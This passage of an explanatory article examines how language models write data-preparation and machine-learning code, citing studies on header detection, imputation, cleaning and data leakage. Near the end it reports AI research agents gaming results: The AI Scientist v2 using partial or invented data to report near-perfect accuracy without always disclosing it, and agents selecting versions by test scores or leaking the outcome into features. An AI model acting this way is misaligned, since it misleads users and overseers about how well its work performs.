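| DuckDB | 0.31% | 9.34% | 0.00% | 40.50% |
| New method | 0.50% | 0.45% | 0.02% | 0.25% |

Both existing tools compare the first row with the rows below it. If a column holds numbers and its first entry is a word, that word is probably the column's name. The comparison fails when every column holds text, as in many Wikipedia tables. DuckDB assumes a header in that case, which explains the 40.5%. The pandas default assumes a header in every file, so it would have been right about every file with one and wrong about the rest.

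The new method applies a list of rules in a fixed order and stops at the first one that gives an answer. Some rules are simple, such as that column names are rarely blank or longer than 100 characters. If the simple rules don't give an answer, the method compares meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a piece of text is about. "Paris" and "Rome" are closer to each other than either is to "city", so the heading "city" stands out from the names below it. Only files that are still undecided go to GPT-5.2, which gets the first 20 rows. It decided 3,335 cases and got 12 wrong.

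The error rates are low, but real files surely lack headers less than half the time. The Wikipedia columns are the fairer test, because the team trained the embedding step on about 4,000 files from Data.gov itself. For someone using a chatbot, the more useful result is that GPT-5.2 seldom failed to recognise a header when it was given the rows. In single-shot generation, the model gets rows only if the user pastes some into the prompt, as Ma and Ji did. If the data are confidential, a model on the user's own computers may be good enough, since van Renen's team got similar results from gpt-oss-120b, an open model that anyone can host.

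### Joining two files

Many requests need more than one table. The manager might have customers in one file and complaints in another, and want to know whether customers who complain are more likely to leave. The code has to match each complaint with a customer using a key, a column that identifies the same customer in both files.

Zhang's team noted that a model merging two CSV files might also invent a shared column instead of going through all the columns to find the real one. In a separate analysis of failed programs, they gave an invented CSV column name as an example of the errors made by o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They didn't report how often models invented a shared column, and most of the problems they listed went away when they changed the prompts. A user can probably avoid this problem by naming the shared column in the request.

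If the language model guesses a column name that isn't in the file, the program crashes and little harm is done. But suppose both files have a column called "id", which holds the customer number in one and the complaint number in the other. Merging on "id" attaches complaint 17 to customer 17, who may never have complained. The result has all the expected columns and a plausible number of rows, but a predictive model trained on it will show little connection between complaints and customers leaving.

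A key that exists in both files but isn't unique causes a different problem. Merging on "city" pairs every customer in a city with every complaint from that city, so 100 customers and 20 complaints in one city become 2,000 rows. Counting the rows before and after the merge reveals this. With `validate="one_to_many"`, pandas also stops the merge with an error if any key value appears more than once in the customer table. That wouldn't catch the two meanings of "id", since the numbers are unique in each file. To catch that, somebody has to pick a few customers and check that the complaints matched to them are theirs.

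### Eight models on biomedical data

The best experiment on how often single-shot code overcomes these obstacles is Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues' *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (2026). It used data from three DREAM challenges, public contests in which teams of researchers build predictive models and the organisers score them on test data the teams haven't seen. The contests provided a record of how well human teams had done on the same tasks, which most tests of generated code lack.

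Two of the four tasks were to estimate how far a pregnancy had advanced, one from gene activity in the mother's blood and the other from DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) in the placenta. The other two were to predict preterm birth (before 37 weeks) and early preterm birth from the mix of bacteria in the vagina. The gene-activity data were in the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a public archive, so the code first had to download them, separate the measurements from the notes about each sample, and then combine the two in a usable table.

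The researchers asked eight LLMs for code in R, a language popular with statisticians, and in Python, for a total of 64 runs. Each LLM had one attempt. The researchers' only changes to the code were to add lines that saved the predictions and to disable lines that installed packages, since they had already installed the necessary ones themselves.

Four LLMs completed no task in either language. These were Llama, Phi-4, Qwen and a distilled (smaller) version of DeepSeek, and the paper describes the locally run models as smaller than the others. The remaining four did much better in R than in Python:

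| Model | R | Python |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All four | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

A run counted as successful if the code trained a predictive model and scored it on the test data, even if it failed to draw the graph the prompt also asked for. Across all eight LLMs, 21 of the 64 runs succeeded.

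No LLM completed the gene-activity task in Python, because the code failed either to retrieve the data from GEO or to parse the notes that came with them. Three of the four successful LLMs did it in R. Sarwal and colleagues point out that guides to R packages from Bioconductor, a collection of tools for biology, include example code for loading GEO data. This fits the pattern with Iris, where LLMs do best on steps that have published examples. But it can't explain the whole gap between R and Python, because without the gene-activity task, the four LLMs still completed 11 of 12 runs in R and 7 of 12 in Python.

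The other recorded causes of failure were:

- loading packages that don't exist
- selecting variables that weren't in the data
- failing to merge the measurements with the information about the samples before training
- calling functions for training or plotting incorrectly

Much of this has to do with getting the data and arranging them in a table. The scores suggest the same, since every failed run got zero out of five, missing even the point for extracting and formatting the data. They may slightly overstate this, because some of the listed errors happened at later steps.

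To see how much the results depended on chance, the researchers gave o3-mini-high, the best performer, the same prompts three more times. It again completed 87.5% of the runs. The accuracy of its predictions varied because it chose different kinds of predictive model or tuned them differently. Of the seven tasks it had completed at first, the original accuracy matched the average of the three repeats for five, was better for one and was worse for one. A user who asks once can expect its code to run about as reliably as the study reports, but can't count on the same accuracy.

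The best generated programs did about as well as the median human team on three tasks and beat every team on the fourth:

| Task | Measure | Best LLM program | Median team | Top team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy, gene activity | RMSE in weeks (lower is better) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Stage of pregnancy, DNA methylation | RMSE in weeks (lower is better) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Preterm birth | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
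| Early preterm birth | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The top team's lead was statistically significant for gene activity and early preterm birth, but not for preterm birth. The LLM's lead on methylation was also significant. GPT-4o's program won the methylation task with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small and works well when the columns (about 360,000 here) far outnumber the rows (about 2,000). The top human team had used several stages of random forests and extra clinical information, and its models took dozens of hours to train, compared with a few for GPT-4o's.

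Matching the median team on the two preterm tasks means little. An AUROC of 0.57 is barely better than guessing, so the median team hardly solved the problem either. On early preterm birth, the top team did far better.

Both sides had some advantages in this comparison. In every contest except the methylation one, the teams got feedback from the test data and could usually submit three to five attempts, and some used additional measurements that the LLMs didn't have. The "best LLM program" is the best of up to eight, picked after the researchers had seen the scores, so it overstates the LLMs' performance in the same way as pass@3. Asking a second LLM for confirmation may not help much, because programs from different LLMs sometimes made identical predictions.

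The study gave the LLMs an easier task than the manager would. The prompts specified the type of data and where to find them, the number of columns, the outcome to predict, how to divide the data for training and testing, and the measure of success. The packages were already installed, and no values were missing. Few ordinary users write such detailed prompts or have such complete spreadsheets, so the success rates in the table are probably higher than they would get with the same LLMs.

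These figures may well be too low for current LLMs. Newer models have replaced all four of the successful ones, and they should make fewer mistakes that come from not knowing a library well, such as loading packages that don't exist. But even a better model can't know the name of a column it hasn't seen or been told about. It can write code that looks for the column and stops with a clear message if it's missing. If it can run code, it can instead open the file before writing the rest.

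## Cleaning and preparing the data

A program that opens the file and finds every column still has to decide what to do with the values. Suppose the manager's spreadsheet has a column for complaints, and two of five customers have a blank there:

| Customer | Complaints in the file | Blanks filled with 0 | Blanks filled with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
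| D | | 0 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Filling the blanks with either zero or the median takes one line of pandas and runs without an error. If staff only type a number when somebody complains, a blank means zero, and using the median makes B and D look more dissatisfied than C, who did complain. If the complaints system lost some records at random, using zero makes unhappy customers look content, and the median is the safer guess. The column looks the same in both cases, so inspecting it can't show which fill is right.

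Statisticians call this step imputation and sort gaps by their cause. Values are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the data, and missing at random if other recorded columns explain the gaps, for example because one branch keeps worse records. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as they would if the company moved its angriest customers' complaints to the legal department. Filling the gaps with zero or the median would then be wrong, though an extra yes-or-no column could at least record which values were missing.

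Decisions about missing data come up often. *Auto-Fill* (2026) cites earlier studies in which up to 45% of real-world tables had missing cells. Placeholders can also hide missing values. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) uses the term "disguised missing value" for a placeholder that is also a permitted value. A range check catches an impossible age of -999, but it can't catch a 0 typed into the complaints column because the form required a number.

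### Categories, scales, outliers and wrong values

Most predictive models accept only numbers, so the code has to convert categories. The manager's program gives each category its own yes-or-no column, but it could number the categories instead. Numbering suits an ordered list such as "small, medium, large", but if Berlin is 0, Paris is 1 and Rome is 2, a linear model treats Rome as twice as far from Berlin as Paris is. A random forest works better with such numbering because its trees can split the sequence in several places.

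Scaling puts columns with different units on a common footing. The usual method, standardisation, replaces each value $x$ with

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the column's mean and $s$ its standard deviation. This matters a lot for k-nearest neighbours, a method that predicts from the most similar rows in the training data. If one customer is 30 years older than another and spends 300 euros a year more, an unscaled comparison almost ignores the age difference. It makes practically no difference to a random forest, which compares one column at a time with a cut-off.

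Outliers are values far from the rest. A resting heart rate of 220 is a mistake, but a customer with 400 phone lines may be the company's biggest client. A routine that drops every row far from the middle would delete both.

Repairing a wrong value takes more information than spotting it. If a recorded heart rate is clearly wrong, for example, the true value might have been 120 or 72. Code can sometimes recompute a value from other columns, such as body mass index from height and weight, or look it up elsewhere. Otherwise, it should blank the cell and treat the value as missing rather than guess.

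A user who asks a chatbot to "clean the data" leaves all of this to the LLM, and beginners may be happy to. For *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), Spreafico, Tassini and colleagues asked 61 people, 41 of them data practitioners, what kind of help they wanted with data preparation. The less experienced ones tended to prefer a single prescribed method to a list of alternatives, which means nobody questions the LLM's first choice.

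### ChatGPT on four clinical datasets

In 2023, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT made such choices without guidance. They uploaded the data from four published clinical studies to ChatGPT Advanced Data Analysis, the GPT-4 feature that could run Python. ChatGPT took less than five minutes per dataset to prepare the data, choose a predictive model and return a probability for each test patient.

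The team compared these predictions with the published results. The original studies hadn't released predictions for individual patients, so a data scientist with five years' experience also rebuilt and optimised the best published models, which allowed a direct statistical comparison.

| Task | Training / test patients | Missing values, training / test | AUROC, as published | AUROC, data scientist | AUROC, ChatGPT |
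|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a rare hormone-producing tumour | 493 / 295 | 30 / 15 | 0.942 | 0.951 | 0.949 |
| Oesophageal cancer | 7,899 / 6,698 | 0 / 0 | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.979 |
| Hereditary hearing loss | 1,209 / 569 | 1 / 0 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| Cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease | 1,712 / 430 | 0 / 0 | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.954 |

ChatGPT beat the published AUROC on all four tasks, but the data scientist did too, so the gain probably has little to do with ChatGPT. Their results did not differ significantly on any task in AUROC, accuracy, F1, sensitivity or specificity (the share of negative cases that a model correctly identifies). The smallest p-value was 0.072.

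This was an impressive result for 2023, but the test sets were fairly small, so it doesn't prove that the two models were equally good. For hearing loss, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's AUROC was 0.726 to 0.817. AUROC also doesn't depend on the decision threshold, and both models missed more than half of the cases in the oesophageal data.

The study is much weaker evidence about data preparation, because there was so little to prepare. About 0.6% of the training values in the tumour dataset's ten columns were missing, and the other three datasets had one missing value between them. The cardiac data consisted entirely of zeros and ones. ChatGPT trained a gradient boosting model for the first two tasks, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, and its reported settings match scikit-learn's defaults. These simple choices were enough for these data, but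 Tayebi Arasteh's team acknowledge that the datasets were well curated and that they hadn't assessed ChatGPT on the messier records that hospitals usually have.

### The missing gene value

ChatGPT mostly filled missing values with the median, but in the hearing-loss dataset it used zero. Each column in that dataset records whether a person has 0, 1 or 2 altered copies of a gene sequence at one site. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues asked about the choice, ChatGPT replied that geneticists often interpret undetected variants as absent. The data scientist, who knew little about genetics, had used the median. The researchers cite the case as an example of the value of domain knowledge.

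The reasoning is good, but choosing zero almost certainly made no difference. Only one of about 174,000 training values was missing, and 98.2% of the values were 0, so the median for that column was very probably 0 too. ChatGPT also described the data as zeros and ones, although some people had two altered copies. It gave its reason only when asked, so its answer doesn't establish why the code used zero.

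Zero could even be the wrong value for a blank. A blank might mean that the laboratory looked for the variant and didn't find it, or that the test failed at that site. Nobody could tell which from the file or from general knowledge of genetics, so somebody would have to ask the laboratory.

### Preparing raw network traffic

In a short student abstract, *Generative AI-Driven Data Transformation for Enhanced Machine Learning Performance*, MacDowell, Setiawan and colleagues (2026) tested newer LLMs on messier data. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 each explored two datasets of computer-network traffic and wrote a Python script to prepare them. The researchers then used the data prepared by the LLMs' scripts, and data they had prepared themselves, to train the same four kinds of predictive model to recognise attacks.

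Of the two datasets, UNSW-NB15 came already cleaned and IDS-IoT2024 was raw. The scores below are macro F1, which averages the F1 of all the classes, so a rare kind of attack counts as much as ordinary traffic.

| Predictive model | UNSW-NB15, manual | UNSW-NB15, LLMs | IDS-IoT2024, manual | IDS-IoT2024, LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.54 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.79 | 0.85–0.88 |
| Decision tree | 0.60 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.73 | 0.87–0.91 |
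| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.73 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.16 | 0.13–0.22 | 0.33 | 0.64–0.79 |

On the clean dataset, the LLMs mostly made the results worse. MacDowell (2025), in *Network Traffic Data Preprocessing*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, attributes this to "over-cleaning". To prepare UNSW-NB15 manually, the researchers only dropped three categorical columns and standardised forty numeric ones. Standardising barely affects a random forest, so the manual preparation that beat the LLMs' scripts was close to leaving the numbers alone. An LLM told to clean a dataset will probably change something whether or not the data need it.

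The large gains on the raw dataset are harder to interpret. Gaussian naive Bayes assumes that the values in each column follow a bell curve within each class, and it had an accuracy of only 0.30 on the manually prepared data. An experienced analyst would probably have noticed that and tried something else. With the other three kinds of predictive model, all the LLMs' versions reached an accuracy of 0.95. They may have shared one useful step that the manual version lacked, but the paper doesn't identify it. The comparison shows that LLMs can prepare data better than a person making a modest effort, which is still useful to someone who couldn't have prepared it themselves.

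The order of the steps also matters. The researchers split IDS-IoT2024 into training and test data before cleaning it by hand, to prevent data leakage. They don't say whether the generated scripts did the same. According to MacDowell's thesis, the prompts included an instruction to use a method that prevents leakage, but the scripts may not have followed that instruction. If the scripts cleaned the whole dataset before splitting it, leakage could explain some of the LLMs' lead.

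The LLMs also had help. The researchers used prompts to guide them through exploring the data, choosing columns, planning the preparation, handling class imbalance and criticising their own code, and adjusted the prompts when a script failed. A beginner who types "prepare this file" gives an LLM none of this guidance.

### Noticing faults in a table

Neither of these experiments shows whether an LLM notices that particular values are wrong. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this by planting faults in clean tables. Data-science experts wrote 53 questions, each with a single correct answer, such as the average taxi fare per mile. They also wrote programs that damaged up to 10% of a table's rows in ways that would change the answer. To answer correctly, an LLM had to find the fault and either repair the value or drop the row.

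These are the percentages of correct answers when the models could run Python:

| Fault | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 98.1 |
| Missing values | 50.9 | 73.6 | 39.6 | 37.7 |
| Placeholders such as -1 or "TEST" | 54.7 | 54.7 | 47.2 | 41.5 |
| Implausible extremes | 83.3 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
| Mixed formats, such as "22 lbs" and "weight = 22" | 79.2 | 73.6 | 64.2 | 73.6 |
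| Contradictions, such as a trip that ends before it starts | 41.1 | 44.6 | 48.2 | 30.4 |

OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered every question about the clean tables but fewer than half of the questions about tables with contradictions, even though the prompt included warnings about all five kinds of fault. In most of these failures, the user would presumably have received a number that looked fine.

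The models often ran standard routines, such as dropping every row with a gap, without working out what was wrong. That helps when the row should be dropped, but dropping a row because its body mass index is missing discards the data of a patient whose index the code could have calculated from height and weight. With code, o4-mini was right on 67.6% of cases where the row should be dropped and 44.8% of those where it had to work out the value from other cells. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.7% and 31.4%.

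Running code did help with large tables. When the models had to answer by reading the table, without running code, their accuracy fell to almost zero on the largest tables, while the versions with Python did about equally well on tables of every size. Pasting a long table into a chat and asking for an average is therefore a bad idea unless the chatbot can run code.

RADAR is deliberately hard. Gu's team encouraged the experts to think of faults that leading models struggle with. An answer had to match the expected one exactly, though in real work there may be several acceptable repairs. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

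Even so, agents built on 2026 models still have trouble with data they haven't checked. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 attempts at research tasks by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It established an "Unvetted-Data" failure in 22.4% of the attempts, with rates for individual models ranging from 16% to 29%.

### Faults that spread over many rows

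Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, looked more closely at which faults agents find. They corrupted the training data of three public datasets, gave an agent a Python session and a description of the data, and asked it to repair the training data so that a fixed program would produce a better predictive model. The agent could submit repaired versions as often as its budget allowed, and after each submission it received the resulting model's score on clean test data. The researchers ran the experiment six times with each of GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

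The agents could correct errors that were visible within a single row. In the Titanic data, for example, the researchers had changed the sex of some surviving women to male, but the passengers' names still contained "Miss." or "Mrs." They had also given some married women ages between 2 and 8. All four models improved the predictions on this dataset, but none matched the performance achieved with the uncorrupted data.

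The models mostly missed errors that only show up when many rows are compared. The clearest case is a table of hotel bookings, where the researchers had added ten days to the time between booking and arrival for every booking in 2016. No model found the change. The models usually started by printing the first rows, summary statistics and counts of missing values, then looked for impossible entries such as negative numbers. A booking made 40 days ahead instead of 30 passes all of those checks. Comparing the averages for each year would have revealed the jump, but an analyst would still have had to decide whether it was an error or people had booked earlier that year. Two data scientists who spent an hour on the hotel data didn't improve the predictions at all, so it would be unfair to call this a weakness of LLMs alone.

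Finding an error didn't guarantee a sensible repair. In a table of food consumption by country, the researchers had inflated the fish figures for eleven landlocked countries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged suspiciously high fish consumption in some landlocked countries. Its code then multiplied every figure above 15 for six of them by 0.3, a factor with no basis in the data. Only two of the six, Afghanistan and Nepal, were among the corrupted countries. Another was Uganda, which could plausibly eat a lot of fish because it borders Africa's largest lake.

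The hotel data contained a similar trap. The researchers had deleted the country from 70% of the Portuguese bookings in 2016 and 2017. Nearly every run that dealt with the gaps filled them with "Other". That's a common and often reasonable choice, but here it hid the fact that most of the bookings with no country were Portuguese. The intact data from 2015 showed that Portugal was by far the best guess.

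Hints generally helped. Strong hints included the location of the errors and some guidance on correcting them, while weak hints included only the names of the affected columns or groups. Weak hints occasionally did harm because the model applied an unsuitable repair to a column it would otherwise have left alone. It can therefore be risky to tell a chatbot "There's something wrong with the ages" without saying what is wrong.

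Gemini also did better when the researchers let it use ten times as many tokens. Its improvement rose from 3.7% to 8.9% on the Titanic data and from 0.1% to 1.9% on the hotel data. But the agents could try a repair and see its score on data known to be clean, which isn't possible for someone who has only a single faulty file.

### Repairs from memory

LLMs can also repair a value if the right one was in their training data. This works better on public data than on a company's own records. In tests of five LLMs, *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) found that they filled gaps less well in private or specialised data, and suggested that they draw on information from the internet.

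Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested this directly with recent models. One of their tables lists real American hospitals and contains errors in which an "x" replaces a letter or digit, as in "Birminghxm". The researchers made copies that replaced the real names with invented ones and kept the errors in the same positions. Some of the invented names used English words and others used meaningless syllables. The LLMs received 20 rows at a time and returned a list of corrections.

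The table gives F1 scores for the columns with names, addresses and numbers that identify a hospital. For repairs, F1 combines the share of the LLM's changes that were right with the share of all errors it repaired correctly. For detection, the LLM only has to pick out the cell that contains the error.

| Model | Repair, real names | Repair, word names | Repair, syllable names | Detection, syllable names |
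|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

With syllable names, three of the four models still found most of the errors but usually replaced them with something wrong. Some of this was unavoidable, because if an "x" covers a digit in a made-up phone number, nobody can work out the digit from the number alone. The sensible response is to mark the cell as damaged, since a guess hides the error. GPT-6.1-Sol did better largely because the researchers had built the names from only 24 syllables, so the other names in the prompt provided clues.

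Invented names also made the model less accurate when the correct answer was still in the table. In a table of films, 190 rows listed three consecutive years instead of one, and the middle year was correct in 88% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the correct year 91% of the time for real films, but only 18% of the time after the researchers replaced the titles with invented ones. With invented titles, it mostly picked the first year. The prompt didn't say which year to choose, so the model seems to have relied on recognising the film. A customer list full of unknown people and small firms is more like the tables with invented names than those with real ones.

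Memory can also lead an LLM to "correct" values that should stay. The researchers entered Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed, and treated Kubrick as the correct value for that table. They did the same with other well-known films and asked four LLMs to clean the table without changing correct cells. The models restored the real director in 39 to 57 of 57 cases, which is reasonable because an ordinary person would also take Kubrick for a mistake. It is more worrying that three models still changed some directors when the prompt explicitly said to favour the table over outside knowledge. GLM-5.3 changed 10, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12 and Qwen3.8-Max 23, while GPT-6.1-Sol changed none.

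The models changed city values much less often than director values. Still, a business file may contain many values that differ from public facts for good reason, such as a billing address in a different city from the firm's headquarters. The survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) warns that current cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against "hallucinated cleaning" and against errors that build up from step to step.

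These results may understate what the models can do, because Yang's team ran them with little or no reasoning and showed them only small pieces of each table. The team also tested TabClean, a system in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a cleaning program for the whole table. It scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on repairing the hospital data, whether the names were real or invented. The same hospital appears in many rows, so a program can restore a damaged name from the undamaged copies. TabClean also perfectly separated cities from states that had run together in a table of breweries. It failed almost completely on the film data, where the missing information was nowhere in the table.

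For someone with an unfamiliar file, having the LLM write a program therefore seems better than having it edit cells one by one, at least when the table contains the information needed to fix its errors. The user, or a colleague who reads Python, can also see which rule the program applied.

High cleaning scores can also be misleading. TabClean scored 0.71 on Rayyan, a table of medical articles, but 94% of its credited repairs reproduced errors in the answer key, where a spreadsheet fault had turned dates such as 1/1/13 into 1/13/01. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored a journal's identification number to the one in PubMed, a database of medical literature, but received no credit because the answer key had "22-Mar" there.

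Users with their own files have no answer key, but they can list every change:

```python
original = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")
cleaned = clean(original.copy())
print(original.compare(cleaned))
```

Here `clean` is the generated function that fills gaps and repairs values, before any scaling or conversion of categories. The last line prints the old and new value of each changed cell. If the function drops rows or columns, the comparison stops with an error.

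## Keeping test data out of training

The `clean` function above works on the whole file. If it fills gaps with a column's median, that median depends on every row, including rows the program later sets aside for testing. The test data then influence the training data, a problem called data leakage. This leak does almost no harm, but others can make a worthless predictive model look good.

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of leakage that a reader can find in the code itself. Later software papers use the same names for them. In the examples below, `x` holds the input columns and `y` holds the outcome.

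Overlap leakage means that some test rows are also training rows. For example, a program might split the data properly and then train on all of it:

```python
train_x, test_x, train_y, test_y = train_test_split(x, y)
model.fit(x, y)                # faulty: x includes the test rows
model.fit(train_x, train_y)    # corrected
```

A program can also leak test data into training by duplicating rows before it splits the data, as some resampling does. One copy of a customer's row can then land in the training data and another in the test data.

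Preprocessing leakage means that the program prepares the training data with information from the test rows. The usual cause is doing two steps in the wrong order:

```python
# faulty
x = StandardScaler().fit_transform(x)
train_x, test_x, train_y, test_y = train_test_split(x, y)

# corrected
train_x, test_x, train_y, test_y = train_test_split(x, y)
scaler = StandardScaler().fit(train_x)
train_x, test_x = scaler.transform(train_x), scaler.transform(test_x)
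```

The corrected version calculates the mean and standard deviation from the training rows and applies them to both sets. Strictly speaking, even the manager's program has this fault, because it turns categories into columns before it splits the file. The score hardly changes, though, because the test rows can only add columns for categories that no training row has.

Multi-test leakage means that the program uses the same test data to choose between models and to report how good the chosen one is:

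```python
# faulty
print(max(m.fit(train_x, train_y).score(test_x, test_y) for m in models))

# corrected
best = max(models, key=lambda m: cross_val_score(m, train_x, train_y).mean())
print(best.fit(train_x, train_y).score(test_x, test_y))
```

Each score in the faulty version is fair on its own, but the highest of several is probably inflated by luck. Suppose ten models are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently on 200 test rows. The best of them will score about 84% on average. The corrected version chooses by cross-validation, which divides the training rows into parts (five by default), trains on all but one, scores the model on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The program then uses the test data only once.

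### High accuracy from random numbers

The program reached an accuracy of 0.76 on random numbers because it picked its 25 columns before splitting the data into training and test sets, an error called preprocessing leakage. A short calculation shows how this error produces such a score, and why cross-validation doesn't help if the program has already picked the columns.

Take one column of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and two classes of 100 rows each. By chance, the column's averages in the two classes typically differ by about 0.14. Among 10,000 such columns, however, the 25 largest differences average about 0.47. Now add up those 25 columns for each row, flipping the sign of any column that points the other way. The two classes' totals then differ by 25 × 0.47 on average, with a standard deviation of √25 = 5 within each class. A cut-off halfway between them classifies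 this share of the rows correctly:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{25 \times 0.47}{2 \times 5}\right) \approx \Phi(1.17) \approx 0.88$$

Here Φ(1.17) is the share of a bell curve that lies below 1.17 standard deviations above its mean.

Cross-validating this simple classifier would also give about 0.88. The program picked the columns for their differences across all 200 rows, so on average those differences also appear in the part left out for scoring. On new rows the differences vanish and accuracy is 0.5. The published demonstration scored lower, at 0.76, probably because its gradient boosting model had only 150 training rows to learn how to combine the columns.

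To avoid the leak, the program has to repeat the choice of columns inside every round of cross-validation:

```python
# faulty
best = SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(x, y)
cross_val_score(RandomForestClassifier(), best, y)

# corrected
steps = make_pipeline(SelectKBest(k=25), RandomForestClassifier())
cross_val_score(steps, x, y)
```

A scikit-learn pipeline bundles the preparation and the model, so each round picks its columns from its own training rows.

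### How much each leak adds

Most files look nothing like 10,000 columns of noise. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran correct and leaky versions of the same analysis on 2,047 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The median dataset had about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. These are average changes in AUROC:

| What the leaky version did | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scaled, encoded or otherwise prepared the columns using all rows | less than +0.005 |
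| Chose columns using all rows, in datasets with many columns for their size | +0.018 |
| Chose among model configurations by their test scores | +0.040 |
| Reported the best of several random seeds | +0.045 |
| Stopped training when the test score looked best | +0.008 |

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as which rows each tree in a random forest is trained on. Changing the seed doesn't make the method better, so the 0.045 is luck. It disappears in datasets with 5,000 rows or more, where test scores vary less by chance.

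Scaling before the split is the standard textbook example of leakage, but Roth found it practically harmless. So the score from a generated script that scales too early is probably still about right. A script that tries twenty models and prints the best test score deserves more suspicion, although it may look more thorough to a beginner. An extra 0.04 is small next to the jump from 0.5 to 0.76, but it can determine whether a model meets a required standard.

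### How often generated code leaks

There doesn't seem to be a good count of how often current LLMs write leaky code for ordinary requests. The best large count is for code that people wrote. Yang and colleagues ran an automatic checker on 107,603 notebooks uploaded to GitHub in September 2021, and it reported leakage in 29.6% of them. Multi-test leakage was the most common kind (18.5%), followed by preprocessing leakage (12.3%) and overlap leakage (6.5%). The overall rate was 33.0% for student assignments and 16.2% for tutorials. The real rates are probably higher, since the checker missed about a third of the leaks in a sample the researchers labelled by hand.

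LLMs learned to code from material like this. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, goes further, asserting that an LLM asked for a classifier will evaluate on the test set because most of its training examples do. He gives no count of LLM output, and 18.5% of notebooks is a large share but not a majority. Evaluating on the test set is also correct when a finished model is scored on it once.

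Better evidence comes from *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Google agent that enters Kaggle competitions by writing a program and repeatedly revising it to raise its validation score, the score on rows held back from the training file. The researchers noticed that the generated scripts sometimes leaked, so they added a checker. Before a script runs, the checker uses a separate LLM prompt to extract the code that prepares the data, look for leakage and rewrite the code if necessary.

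In one script, the agent had joined the training and test files and filled missing values with the median of the combined data. Going by Roth's results, that would barely matter. The more serious leak came in a competition to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship had been "transported". Without the checker, the agent built new input columns from the outcome. Its validation accuracy rose from 0.819 to 0.868, while accuracy on the competition's test data fell from 0.803 to 0.734. The new columns worked on the validation rows because those came from the training file, which contained the outcome, but they couldn't work on the test file, which had no outcome column. Nam and colleagues don't report how often the checker found a leak, and most of their experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old.

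Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave the systems an invented classification task and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method couldn't be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. But in five runs The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. The system didn't always disclose the change of data in its finished papers.

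Both systems also let test scores influence which of several versions of an experiment they chose to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this selection step five versions and reversed their test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that version in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. This multi-test leakage happens outside the scripts, so someone could read the chosen script line by line without finding it.

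In the DREAM study, by contrast, Sarwal and colleagues report that none of their four successful LLMs tried to leak information between training and test data. Their prompts had fixed the split in advance, so the code didn't have to make one. That probably explains part of the good result, but not all of it, because Kaggle also supplies separate files and the MLE-STAR agent joined them anyway. The DREAM programs had less reason to join the files because there were no missing values to fill. The LLMs were also given no scores, so they couldn't revise their code toward a leaky version because it scored better.

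### What the final score conceals

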